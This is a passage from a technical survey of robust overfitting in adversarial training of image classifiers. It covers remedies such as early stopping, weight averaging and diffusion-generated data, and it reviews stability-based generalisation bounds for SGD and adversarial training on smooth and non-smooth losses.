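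The attack on the validation images must be strong enough for early stopping to select a robust checkpoint. Gowal and colleagues trained one large network with a method called MART and measured 71.08% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, but 60.63% under their stronger attacks. Training had produced gradients that misled the weaker attack, a failure known as gradient masking. Early stopping with a weak validation attack could therefore select a checkpoint with masked gradients instead of the most robust one.

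Early stopping can also sacrifice some clean accuracy. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, a 2023 paper on softer training labels, lists as a drawback that the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy is often not the one with the best clean accuracy.

### Regularisation, augmentation and wider networks

Rice and colleagues then tested whether the usual remedies for ordinary overfitting could prevent robust overfitting and let them train to the end. They tuned each remedy separately on CIFAR-10 with the 18-layer network.

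| Remedy | Robust test error, best checkpoint | Robust test error, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation images | 46.7% | 46.9% (selected checkpoint) |
| Penalty on absolute weights (ℓ1) | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on squared weights (ℓ2) | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (blanks out a patch of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
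| Extra images with automatic labels | 40.2% | 47.1% |

A second table in the paper lists the final ℓ2 result as 51.4%, but the 8.8-point increase printed beside it is consistent only with the 55.2% figure.

Mild weight penalties and data augmentation also left the overfitting in place, while strong settings kept the network from fitting even the training images. A strong enough weight penalty reduced the robust generalisation gap to almost zero, but training and test errors were both high. Combining these remedies with early stopping gave about the same error as early stopping alone.

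Extra data was the exception. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 web images from 80 Million Tiny Images and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. Each batch was half original and half new images. The robust test error no longer drifted upwards, but it fluctuated over a range of almost ten percentage points from epoch to epoch, even after the training error had levelled off. That range is too wide to come from measurement error on 10,000 test images, so some checkpoints really were much better than others. Choosing a checkpoint therefore remained useful after the overfitting had mostly gone, and the best one had a robust test error of 40.2%.

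Using a larger network did not prevent robust overfitting either. In double descent, test error falls as a network grows, then rises, then falls again, so very large networks can generalise well even though they are able to memorise their training data. Rice and colleagues trained 28-layer networks of increasing width and found this curve in robust test error. Longer training, like greater width, lets a network fit its data more closely, but at every width the final checkpoint was clearly worse than the best one. Doubling the width factor from 10 to 20 lowered the best error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%, so the wider network at the end of training was still worse than the narrower one stopped early.

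Width and training time therefore had separate effects, and double descent with model size could not explain why longer training hurts. The runs lasted only 200 epochs, so the error might still fall again with much longer training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Robust overfitting is easy to confuse with catastrophic overfitting, which affects training against single-step attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a fraction of the computation that PGD does, so many people would like to train with it. But the network can learn to resist the points that one step reaches while staying vulnerable to other points in the same ball. Robustness to PGD then drops dramatically during training, as *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes.

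Attacking a batch of training images with PGD can detect catastrophic overfitting. It does not detect robust overfitting, because robust accuracy on the training images keeps improving under the same attack. Catastrophic overfitting is a failure of the inner maximisation, in which the loss that training minimises falls far below the true robust training loss R̂. Both R̂ and R are then high, whereas in robust overfitting only R is high.

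Rice and colleagues separated catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting experimentally. FGSM training with a step size of 10/255 eventually collapsed when run to convergence. With a step size of 7/255 it did not collapse, but the robust test error still climbed from 53.7% at its best to 59.8%. They avoided this rise by training for just 50 epochs, with a learning rate that rose once and then fell to zero, which gave a final robust test error of 53.2%. Training for too many epochs on this schedule brought the overfitting back, so the short schedule is a form of early stopping with the number of epochs fixed in advance.

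Work on catastrophic overfitting has focused mainly on the attack used in training. You and Lee survey methods that start the attack's single step from a better point, adapt the step's size, or penalise networks whose gradients change direction within the perturbation ball. Their method replaces the training loss with an upper bound that is quadratic in the change in the network's output, so that training can reduce the robust loss without a stronger attack.

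### Averaged weights and softer labels

Stochastic weight averaging leaves training itself unchanged. Alongside the current weights w, one keeps a running average and uses it for prediction. In the simplest form, the average starts at a chosen epoch and gives every saved set of weights the same influence. A common variant is the exponential moving average,

w̄ ← τ w̄ + (1 − τ) w,

which one updates after every step with τ slightly below 1. The influence of any past set of weights then shrinks by a factor τ at each step, so the average mostly reflects the last 1/(1 − τ) steps.

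Gowal and colleagues found that the moving average of the weights raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.41 points without extra data and by 0.73 with it. The averaged network also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, while the ordinary network's peak is brief, so a small error in the stopping time lowers robust accuracy less with averaging. Stability bounds from 2022 also cover averaged weights and suggest a stopping time.

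Weight averaging does not remove robust overfitting. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) plotted the averaged network's robust accuracy over a full run and saw it decline after the learning rate dropped. This is unsurprising because the average mainly reflects recent weights. With their settings for training without added data (τ = 0.999 and batches of 512 images), it covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, or ten epochs. The learning rate drops two-thirds of the way through 400 epochs, which leaves 133 epochs for later weights to replace the good ones in the average. By the end, the weights from before the drop contribute about two parts in a million.

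In their 2021 conference paper *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues combined weight averaging with softer labels. Standard training labels put all the probability on one class. Chen and colleagues instead used knowledge distillation, training the network partly to match the outputs of two networks trained earlier, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training. They started averaging the weights at the first drop in the learning rate, when robust overfitting begins.

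It is uncertain how much each part contributes to the benefit. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes robust overfitting to wrong labels. After an attack, an image may no longer warrant a label that assigns full confidence to its original class, and a network that trains long enough memorises the discrepancy. In the paper's experiments, distillation alone, from a single adversarially trained teacher, mitigated the overfitting when the softness of the labels was well tuned. The effect of weight averaging may depend strongly on the starting epoch and on τ, according to the same paper.

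### Added and generated images

Rebuffi and colleagues found that augmentation could improve robust accuracy when combined with weight averaging. Rice and colleagues had seen no gain from mixup over early stopping, because its best checkpoint was no better than those of other methods. But robust accuracy with mixup did not fall late in training, so there were many good checkpoints to average. With weight averaging, mixup outperformed the standard random crops, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, did better still. Across ten networks trained with each method, robust accuracy averaged 54.44% with random crops and 57.50% with CutMix, with standard deviations below 0.4 points.

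Adding new images produced larger gains. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 web images to the CIFAR-10 training set, robust overfitting disappeared, even without weight averaging. They then tested images from three generative models trained only on the original 50,000 images, drawing a million from each model. All three sets raised robust accuracy at the best mixing ratio, but only the images from a diffusion model (a network that turns random noise into an image by gradually removing the noise) prevented robust overfitting.

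They offer an explanation based on similarity. For 10,000 images of each kind, they looked up the most similar image among the CIFAR-10 training images, the CIFAR-10 test images and the other new images. Mixup images were closest to a training image in 96% of cases and to a test image in 0.3%. The corresponding figures were 84% and 4% for CutMix, 22% and 20% for diffusion images, and 30% and 29% for the web images. Diffusion images were thus closest to an unseen test image about as often as to one of the training images that the generator learned from, so training on them covers regions where test images lie.

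Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept nearly the same recipe but switched to a newer diffusion model that produces better images. They report that training on these images eliminates robust overfitting. The table covers one architecture, a 70-layer Wide ResNet, on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ radius 8/255.

| Addition to the 50,000 original images | Robust accuracy | Source |
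|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | Gowal and colleagues |
| CutMix | 60.1% | Rebuffi and colleagues |
| 1 million diffusion images | 63.6% | Rebuffi and colleagues |
| 1 million diffusion images and CutMix | 64.2% | Rebuffi and colleagues |
| 500,000 web images | 65.9% | Gowal and colleagues |
| 50 million images from the newer diffusion model | 70.7% | Wang and colleagues |

Less repetition, which makes images harder to memorise, does not quite explain this, because the original images were repeated as often with added data as without it. Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 400 epochs without added data, so the network saw each original image 400 times. The last run in the table lasted the equivalent of 2,000 CIFAR-10 epochs, or 100 million images. A fifth of these were originals, so the network again saw each original 400 times, but it saw each generated image only 1.6 times on average. Repetition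 of the originals is evidently not sufficient for robust overfitting when most of each batch is nearly new.

More data should help in a stability argument, because replacing one of n examples has less effect as n grows. For web images, n is the total number of images. Counting generated images is less straightforward because the diffusion model learned from the original photographs, so replacing one photograph could change the model and every image it generates. A bound for the whole procedure therefore cannot just substitute 1,050,000 for 50,000.

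The quality of extra training data matters as well as the quantity. Gowal and colleagues selected web images by how confidently a classifier assigned them to a CIFAR-10 class. With plain adversarial training, robust accuracy was 57.29% with 200,000 of these images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. The last half-million images were less relevant and did not improve robust accuracy.

### Training at scale since 2024

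*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), a later scaling study, avoided repetition by generating enough synthetic CIFAR-10 images for each scaling run to use every image only once. It used the TRADES loss, weight averaging with τ = 0.995 and cosine learning-rate decay. Because each image is new to the network when it arrives, the average loss on arriving images estimates the expected loss on fresh synthetic images, and no generalisation gap can build up through memorisation. The difference between synthetic and real images remains, and more training steps on images from the same generator cannot remove it.

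Bigger datasets also have diminishing returns if the network stays the same size. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports this for certified robustness, which is established by proving that no permitted perturbation changes the answer rather than by testing with an attack. Each doubling of the data helped less than the one before, and the curves flattened with more epochs. The lower quality of the generated images may partly explain this.

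Robust overfitting is as easy to reproduce on the original CIFAR-10 data as it was in 2020. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) plots training and test curves for ℓ∞ radii of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. Late in training, robust test accuracy falls more at the larger radii and comparatively little at 2/255. A theory of robust overfitting should therefore predict that it depends on ε as well as on T.

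*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure mode of adversarial training and says that early stopping and weight averaging only partly alleviate it. It cites studies from 2018 to 2024 for this, so it is weak evidence about training with tens of millions of images. The direct evidence for that regime is still the 2021 and 2023 experiments, in which the decline disappeared. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains from a second use of diffusion models, in which a classifier is trained to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model.

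It is less clear whether the leading recipes of 2025 and 2026 still select an early checkpoint. Rebuffi and colleagues selected one in 2021, using 1,024 validation images, even in runs where added data had removed the overfitting. If robust accuracy holds steady to the end of training, the selected checkpoint may be one of the last, so selection changes the result very little. Selection still takes little extra computation and guards against fluctuations like those Rice and colleagues saw with web images. When training on a fixed set of 50,000 photographs, it still raises robust accuracy by several percentage points.

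## Stability of gradient descent on smooth and non-smooth losses (2016–2020)

One can derive a generalisation bound that depends on the length of training by tracking the weights at each step. Hardt and colleagues did this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on ordinary losses, and later stability bounds for adversarial training build on their argument. Their argument assumes that the loss is smooth, but the robust loss generally has kinks. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) drops the smoothness assumption but keeps convexity.

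### Smooth convex losses

Suppose two training sets of n examples differ at only one position. We train on both from the same starting weights, drawing the same random position from each set at every step. We write f(w; z) for the loss of weights w on example z, and δₜ for the distance between the two weight vectors after t steps. This distance stays at zero until we draw the position where the sets differ.

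Most steps use an example that both sets share. Let the weight vectors before such a step be u and v, with gradients g and g′ on that example. After a step of size η, the squared distance between them is

‖u − v‖² − 2η⟨g − g′, u − v⟩ + η²‖g − g′‖².

If f is convex and β-smooth, the inner product in the middle term is at least ‖g − g′‖²/β. The middle term therefore subtracts at least (2η/β)‖g − g′‖², while the last term adds η²‖g − g′‖², so the step cannot increase the distance if η ≤ 2/β. For the loss w², which has β = 2, a step multiplies the distance between any two weights by |1 − 2η|, which exceeds 1 only when η is above 1.

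With probability 1/n, the step uses the example that differs. The two gradients may then point in opposite directions, but for an L-Lipschitz loss neither is longer than L. Each weight vector moves by at most ηL, so the distance grows by at most 2ηL. Averaging over the random draw gives

E δₜ₊₁ ≤ E δₜ + 2ηL/n.

After T steps, the expected distance is at most 2LηT/n. The loss changes by at most L times the distance, so the generalisation gap is at most

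2L²ηT/n.

If the step size varies, the sum of the step sizes replaces ηT. Training in batches does not change the bound. A batch of b examples includes the differing one with probability b/n, but that example supplies only 1/b of the gradient, so the expected addition per step is still 2ηL/n.

The bound does not contain the number of weights or their norms, and it grows in proportion to training time. If the loss is strongly convex, the bound no longer depends on time. A loss is λ-strongly convex if it remains convex after subtracting (λ/2)‖w‖², and adding a penalty on squared weights makes any convex loss strongly convex. For η ≤ 1/β, each shared step then multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ηλ, so differences from earlier steps shrink. Hardt and colleagues bound the gap by 2L²/(λn) for any number of steps, which is smaller than 2L²ηT/n once ηT exceeds 1/λ.

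Averaging the weights over the whole run halves the general convex bound, to L²ηT/n, because a separation that arises late affects only a few of the vectors in the average. For these averaged weights, Hardt and colleagues add a standard bound on the optimisation error. The excess risk is then at most

D²/(2ηT) + L²η/2 + L²ηT/n,

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the minimiser of the training loss. For a fixed step size, this is smallest when ηT = (D/L)√(n/2). As an illustration, set L = D = 1 and η = 0.01, and take the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 391 steps per epoch. The best stopping time is about 15,800 steps, or 40 epochs, at which point the bound is 0.011. After 200 epochs it is 0.021. Smooth convex losses therefore already give some reason to stop early, but training five times too long costs only 0.01 in this example.

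If one also chooses the step size to suit T, the bound becomes (DL/√n)·√((n + 2T)/T), which falls towards √2·DL/√n as T increases.

### Smooth losses without convexity

Networks do not have convex losses, and on a non-convex loss a shared example can push the weights apart. Two weights on either side of the peak of cos w, for instance, move down opposite slopes. Smoothness still limits the damage: the gradients differ by at most β times the distance, so one step multiplies the distance by at most 1 + ηβ. The recursion becomes

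E δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + ηβ) E δₜ + 2ηL/n.

With a constant step size, every separation grows like compound interest, and the solution is

E δ_T ≤ (2L/(βn)) · ((1 + ηβ)^T − 1).

With L = β = 1, η = 0.01 and n = 50,000, the bound reaches 1 after about 1,020 steps, which is less than three epochs. From then on it is useless for a loss between 0 and 1, and after 200 epochs its value has more than 300 digits.

Hardt and colleagues avoid exponential growth by letting the step size fall at least as fast as c/t, where c is a constant. The growth factors from step t₀ to step T then multiply to about (T/t₀)^(βc), a power of T instead of an exponential. This factor is still large if the weights separate at the very beginning, so the proof also uses the fact that SGD usually takes many steps before it reaches the differing example. The probability of meeting that example within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n.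 If losses lie between 0 and 1, such an early meeting can contribute at most t₀/n to the stability bound. Otherwise the separation begins after t₀, when the steps are already smaller. Together,

gap ≤ t₀/n + (2L²/(β(n − 1))) · (T/t₀)^(βc).

A larger t₀ increases the t₀/n term and reduces the other one. Hardt and colleagues choose t₀ to balance them approximately and arrive at

gap ≤ ((1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1)) · (2cL²)^(1−q) · T^q, with q = βc/(βc + 1).

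Xiao and colleagues simplify this bound to order T^q/n in their 2024 paper. Since q is between 0 and 1, the bound grows more slowly than T. It tends to zero as n increases if T grows more slowly than n^(1/q). For β = c = L = 1, q is ½, and the full bound with 50,000 examples is 0.016 after 78,200 steps.

That is smaller than the convex bound for a constant step size of 0.01, but only because the steps shrink so quickly. Step sizes of 1/t add up to about 12 over 78,200 steps, compared with 782 for a constant 0.01, so the network may be far from fitting its data. Raising c to 9 allows longer steps, but it increases q to 0.9 and the bound to 0.75. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes the non-convex result as quantitatively much weaker than the convex one. The non-convex result also depends on random sampling. Full-batch gradient descent uses every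 example in every step, including the first, and Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for it on non-convex losses.

Hardt, Recht and Singer also directly measured the distance between the weights of paired networks, trained with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one example. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a text dataset. The distance grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory gives an exponential bound, so the bound is pessimistic. The generalisation gap tended to rise with the distance, and halving the step size roughly halved the gap. On ImageNet, the weights separated considerably less when the differing example came at the end of each epoch than at the beginning. None of the networks was trained adversarially.

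*Stability of SGD* (2021) reported the first lower bounds on the uniform stability of SGD for smooth losses. Its analysis suggests that explaining generalisation in deep learning will need assumptions beyond the usual ones.

### Convex losses without smoothness

The convex proof uses smoothness only to show that a step on a shared example never drives the two sets of weights further apart. This fails at a kink, as it did for the two copies of the one-dimensional robust classifier, because nearly equal weights can receive quite different gradients from the same example. Steps on shared examples can then increase the distance between the weights, and nearly all training steps use shared examples.

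Convexity still gives some control. It guarantees that ⟨g − g′, u − v⟩ is not negative, so the middle term in the formula for the squared distance cannot increase it. The last term, η²‖g − g′‖², has nothing to cancel it and can be as large as 4L²η². A shared step therefore gives

δₜ₊₁² ≤ δₜ² + 4L²η².

After T such steps, the squared distance is at most 4L²η²T, so the distance is at most 2Lη√T. This bound grows with √T instead of T because, in the worst case, each push is at right angles to the existing separation, so the lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem instead of adding.

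Bassily and colleagues solve the recursion with the differing example included. They keep the weights inside a ball of radius R by projecting them back after each step, which never increases the distance between two vectors. The expected distance is then at most

min{ 2R, 4L(η√T + ηT/n) },

and the generalisation gap is at most L times this. They prove the same bound for full-batch gradient descent and for SGD that goes through the examples in a fixed order. For SGD that draws single examples, they also show that the η√T term carries an extra factor of about T/n during the first pass, because the differing example may not have come up yet. The factor disappears once T reaches n.

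More data does not reduce the η√T term. After K passes over n training examples, T = Kn and the term is η√(Kn), so doubling the dataset with the same step size and number of passes makes it about 1.4 times as large.

### An example that attains the bound

One might hope that a better proof would remove the η√T term. Bassily and colleagues rule this out with a convex problem on which the weights really do separate that far. It has only two kinds of example, A and B, and D weights:

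- f(w; A) = max{0, w₁ − ν, …, w_D − ν}, where ν is a tiny positive number.
- f(w; B) = −(w₁ + … + w_D)/K, where K is very large.

One training set contains only copies of an example A, and the other has one copy replaced by a different example B. Both runs start with all weights at zero, where the loss on A is flat, so the weights never change in the run without B.

The other run also stays at zero until it draws B. That step raises every weight by η/K, which is tiny but enough to lift them all just above ν. The loss on A is now slightly positive, and its gradient involves only one of the tied largest weights. The next step on A lowers that weight by η. Another weight is then the largest, and the following step lowers it by η too. After s of these steps, s different weights are each near −η, so the vector has length η√s.

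B moves the weights only slightly, but this is enough to move them off a flat region, after which the shared examples produce nearly all of the separation. The construction needs at least T weights, or 1/η² if that is smaller. With η = 0.01, 10,000 weights are enough, far fewer than an image classifier has. Averaging the weights over the run does not help, because a lower bound of the same order holds for the average.

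The construction also depends on the starting point. Neural networks normally start from random weights, and Bassily and colleagues point out that a random start would keep the runs from reaching the region where the kinks lie, or from separating there in the same way. They leave finding lower bounds that hold under such randomness as an open problem.

Weight vectors can also be far apart when the generalisation gap is small. Here, both weight vectors have almost no loss on A or B at the end of training, so there is no overfitting. Uniform stability would still be poor if a third kind of example, with loss ‖w‖, were possible but almost never occurred, because the definition covers every possible example, however rare.

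### The sizes of the two terms

The table below gives both bounds for L = 1, η = 0.01 and n = 50,000, counting each batch of 128 images as one step. The constants are illustrative and do not come from measurements on a network. The last column omits the constant factor in front of η√T.

| Epochs | Steps T | Smooth bound, 2ηT/n | Non-smooth term, η√T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 391 | 0.00016 | 0.20 |
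| 10 | 3,910 | 0.0016 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 19,550 | 0.0078 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 78,200 | 0.031 | 2.8 |

After 200 epochs, the smooth bound would still be informative for a loss between 0 and 1. The non-smooth term is 2.8, about ninety times as large, and exceeds any generalisation gap such a loss could have. Doubling n while keeping T fixed would halve the smooth bound but leave the non-smooth term unchanged.

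The non-smooth term also rises early, reaching half of its final value by epoch 50. With a varying step size, it becomes the square root of the sum of the squared step sizes, which gives large steps even more influence than the plain sum of step sizes does. On the schedule that Rice and colleagues used for their main CIFAR-10 run, it would increase by only 0.25% between epochs 100 and 150, compared with 5% for the plain sum.

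Reducing the step size lowers the non-smooth term. To bring it down to 0.031 over the same 78,200 steps, η would have to be about 0.0001. The step sizes would then add up to 9 instead of 782, and the training loss might remain high. Keeping both errors small requires smaller steps and many more of them. Bassily and colleagues use

η = R/(L·n^(3/2)) and T = n².

With R = L = 1, η√T and ηT/n then both equal 1/√n, and the optimisation error is of the same order. The excess risk is therefore of order 1/√n, the best possible rate for this class of problems.

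For 50,000 examples, this means 2.5 billion steps of size 9 × 10⁻⁸, or 50,000 epochs if each step uses one example. Xing and colleagues call such a choice impractical. Within this analysis, decreasing the step size during training still requires at least order n² steps. A small optimisation error requires the step sizes to sum to at least order √n, and stability requires the square root of the sum of their squares to be at most order 1/√n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum over T steps is at most √T times that square root, so T must be at least of order n².

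### Test loss after the first pass

SGD can perform well on test data even when its stability is poor. With a step size of order 1/√n, one pass over the data reaches the optimal excess risk of order 1/√n on convex losses, smooth or not. The proof does not use stability. It relies on every example being new, which means that each step follows the gradient of the population loss on average. The stability bound gives no useful guarantee here because η√T is about 1 at the end of the pass.

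The second pass is different. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that with the same step size, one further pass can raise the population loss to a constant that does not shrink with n. More generally, they found that from the second pass onward the worst-case population loss on non-smooth convex problems is of order

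1/(ηT) + η√T.

The η√T term therefore reflects real overfitting on some problems, which the example with A and B could not show. By contrast, for a smooth convex loss with L = 1, the bound of Hardt and colleagues limits the generalisation gap from the same training (η = 1/√n and two passes) to 4/√n, or about 0.018 for 50,000 examples.

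## The first stability bounds for adversarial training (2021)

The first two stability analyses of adversarial training differ in whether they treat the robust loss as smooth. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, assume that the inner maximisation is strongly concave, which makes the robust loss smooth and restores a bound of order ηT/n. Xing and colleagues drop that assumption and get the much larger bound for non-smooth losses, which includes an η√T term. They then try to avoid the points where the loss is not smooth by adding noise during training.

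### When the inner maximisation is strongly concave

Farnia and Ozdaglar study min-max learning in general. One of their algorithms, GDmax, solves the inner maximisation exactly before every gradient step on the weights, as an idealised form of adversarial training would. They assume the loss ℓ is jointly β-smooth in the weights and the input x, and λ-strongly concave in x, which means ℓ + (λ/2)‖x‖² is still concave in x.

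Such a loss has only one worst input in the ball, because if two inputs both attained the maximum, strong concavity would make the loss at their midpoint higher. The worst input also moves gradually as the weights change. Let x₁ be the worst input for weights u and x₂ the one for weights v.

1. At weights v, strong concavity and the fact that x₂ is the maximiser make the slope at x₁ in the direction of x₂ at least λ‖x₁ − x₂‖.
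2. At weights u, the slope at x₁ in the same direction is at most zero, because x₁ is already the maximiser.
3. Smoothness limits the difference between these two slopes to β‖u − v‖. Hence ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ (β/λ)‖u − v‖.

By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the robust loss is the gradient of ℓ at the worst input. Let x₁ and x₂ be the worst inputs for weights u and v. Moving from u to v changes the gradient by at most β‖u − v‖ through the weights and β‖x₁ − x₂‖ through the input. Since ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ (β/λ)‖u − v‖, the robust loss is smooth with constant β(1 + β/λ).

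A one-dimensional example with loss wx′ − (λ/2)(x′ − 1)², where the attacker may move x′ by up to 0.6 from 1, shows the effect of λ. The worst input is 1 + w/λ, clipped to the range from 0.4 to 1.6. With λ = 1, weights of 0.01 and −0.01 give worst inputs of 1.01 and 0.99, and the robust loss near w = 0 is w + w²/2, which has no kink. With λ = 0.01, the same weights give worst inputs of 1.6 and 0.4. The robust loss is still smooth at zero, but its second derivative there is 100, and the kink returns as λ falls to zero.

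If the loss is also convex in the weights and the step size is at most 2 divided by the new smoothness constant, the bound of Hardt and colleagues, 2L²ηT/n, applies to the robust generalisation gap.

For losses that are not convex in the weights, Farnia and Ozdaglar use step sizes c/t and obtain a bound of order T^q/n, the same form as for ordinary training. The exponent is different: q = a/(a + 1), with a = βc(1 + β/(2λ)), so it approaches 1 as the concavity weakens. With β = c = L = 1, 50,000 examples and 78,200 steps, the bound of Hardt and colleagues for ordinary training is 0.016. The bound for adversarial training is 0.04 for β/λ = 1, 0.40 for β/λ = 10 and 1.3 for β/λ = 100. The last value exceeds 1, so when the concavity is that weak, the bound gives no information about a loss between 0 and 1.

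The loss of an image classifier is not strongly concave in the input, even with a small concavity constant. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions, and inside each region its outputs are linear functions of the input. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is convex in those outputs, so inside each region the loss is convex in the input, whereas the theorem needs strong concavity. Xiao and colleagues reject the assumption as unrealistic, and add that a bound of order ηT/n does not match the poor generalisation of adversarial training. Farnia and Ozdaglar acknowledge that the maximised loss is generally non-smooth without strong concavity, and they give no bound for GDmax in that case.

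They do give a bound, of order T^q/n, for an algorithm that updates both sides at once with small gradient steps. It does not carry over to PGD training, which computes a new attack for every example instead of slowly updating an old one. Their experiments with deep networks also concern a different problem, training generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces artificial data and another tries to distinguish them from real data. When both networks took one step at a time, training and test losses stayed close. With 100 maximisation steps for every minimisation step, a considerable gap opened after 30,000 iterations. Xing and colleagues point out that the two min-max problems differ, and in their own analysis an inexact attack makes the stability bound larger, so the GAN results do not imply that adversarial training should use weaker attacks.

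### Bounds without concavity

Xing and colleagues assume only that the ordinary loss is L-Lipschitz and convex in the weights, and that the weights stay in a ball of radius r. The robust loss inherits both properties, so the non-smooth bound of Bassily and colleagues applies to it directly. With step sizes ηₜ, the expected distance between the weights from neighbouring training sets is at most of order

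min{ r, L√(Σηₜ²) + LΣηₜ/n }.

With a constant step size, the second expression is L(η√T + ηT/n), for SGD and full-batch gradient descent alike.

An upper bound of this size might only reflect a weak proof, so Xing and colleagues also construct a case in which adversarial training really is that unstable. They find an attack radius ε and an ordinary loss, differentiable and convex in the weights, for which the distance is at least of order

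- min{1, T/n} · η√T + ηT/n for SGD,
- min{1, η√T + ηT/n} for full-batch gradient descent.

As in the bound of Bassily and colleagues, the factor T/n lowers the η√T term for SGD only during the first pass. After 5,000 single-example steps of size 0.01 on 50,000 examples, T/n is 0.1 and η√T is 0.71. Ignoring constants, the lower bound is then 0.07 for SGD and 0.71 for gradient descent.

The construction adapts the two kinds of example that Bassily and colleagues used. Each input has D coordinates, all equal to a tiny number ν, and a switch that is either 0 or 1. The attack is too small to flip the switch. When the switch is 0, the loss is a smooth approximation of max{0, w₁ − x₁, …, w_D − x_D}. When it is 1, the loss is −(w₁ + … + w_D)/K, where K is large. Every example in the two training sets has the switch at 0, except for one example in one of the sets, which has it at 1.

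As before, the weights stay at zero until training reaches the odd example, because the first loss is flat there even under attack (ε is smaller than ν). That step raises every weight to η/K, which is just above ν, so all the weights tie for the largest. The attacker's best move is then to lower a single input coordinate by ε. This breaks the tie, and the gradient step lowers the corresponding weight by nearly η. The next attack picks another weight. After s such steps, the two runs are about η√s apart.

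On clean inputs, nothing breaks the tie. A smooth maximum that treats the weights alike lowers each by only η/D, so the two runs end up about η/√D apart. With η = 0.01 and D = 10,000, this distance is 0.0001, but under attack it can reach about 1. Xing and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is less stable than ordinary training even when the ordinary loss is smooth.

Their example supports a slightly weaker conclusion: an attack can destabilise training on a differentiable loss, but perhaps only at step sizes larger than those known to be safe for ordinary training. For the attack to single out one weight, the gradient must turn from one weight to another when the input changes by roughly ε, so β must be at least about 1/ε. Since the construction also needs ε to be below η/K, the step size is far above 2/β, the largest step for which Hardt and colleagues guarantee stability on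 clean data.

The schedule that balances the optimisation error against the stability bound is again T = n² steps of size n^(−3/2). This schedule is impractical, so Xing and colleagues change the algorithm instead.

An appendix to their paper covers losses that are not convex in the weights. With step sizes c/t and an exact attack, the distance for SGD is at most of order L(T/n)^q, where q = βc/(βc + 1), compared with T^q/n for ordinary training. Xing and colleagues argue from this comparison for using fewer steps in adversarial training, in line with the early stopping that Rice and colleagues recommend. But the SGD bound is too strict to use as a stopping rule, because it tends to zero only if T is much smaller than n. With single-example steps, that means stopping well before the end of the first epoch. For full-batch gradient descent, the bound is of order L·T^(βc) and does not shrink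 as n grows.

### Two sources of kinks

Linear regression shows where the kinks come from. Against a Euclidean attack of radius ε, the squared loss (⟨w, x⟩ − y)² becomes

h(w; x, y) = ( |⟨w, x⟩ − y| + ε‖w‖ )².

The term ε‖w‖ has the same corner at w = 0 as in logistic regression. The other corner is at ⟨w, x⟩ = y, where the model fits a training example exactly and no single direction of attack is best.

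Training can drive the weights to this second corner. With one weight, x = y = 1 and ε = 0.2, the slope of the robust loss is −0.32 just below w = 1 and 0.48 just above it. The minimum is therefore at the corner, and gradient descent with a fixed step size keeps jumping across it.

An ℓ∞ attack replaces ‖w‖ with the sum of the weights' absolute values, which has a kink wherever any single weight is zero. These kinks cover a much larger set than those of ‖w‖, so Xing and colleagues expect ℓ∞ training to be less stable.

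### Adding noise to weights and inputs

The kinks occupy only a thin set of weights and inputs, so a small random shift will usually move training away from them. Each step of the algorithm Xing and colleagues propose works as follows.

1. Copy the current weights and add independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the copy.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the training input.
3. Attack the noisy input, using the noisy weights to compute the perturbation.
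4. Compute the gradient of the loss at the noisy weights and the attacked input.
5. Use this gradient to update the original weights, without the noise, and project the result back onto the ball of radius r.

The noise therefore affects where the algorithm computes the gradient, but is not added to the stored weights. In the stability proof, two runs on neighbouring training sets receive the same noise. If the noise leaves both runs at least a distance ζ from a kink, the gradient changes at a rate of at most B/ζ, where B depends on the data and the model. For step sizes up to ζ/B, a step on a shared example then cannot move the runs' weights further apart, just as for a smooth convex loss.

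How often the noise fails depends on the shape of the kink. If there are d weights and the noise on them has a typical length of ξ, the probability of landing within ζ of the origin is of order (ζ/ξ)^d. This is about 10⁻¹⁰ for ten weights and ζ a tenth of ξ. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the noise fails if even one weight lands near zero, and the corresponding estimate is dζ/ξ. With the same numbers this equals 1, so there is no guarantee unless ζ is much smaller, which also requires a much smaller step size.

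Let P be the largest probability, over all permitted weights and all training examples, that the noise leaves training near a kink. For a constant step size and an exact attack, Xing and colleagues bound the expected distance by a constant times

(√P + 1/√n) · η√T + (P + 1/n) · ηT.

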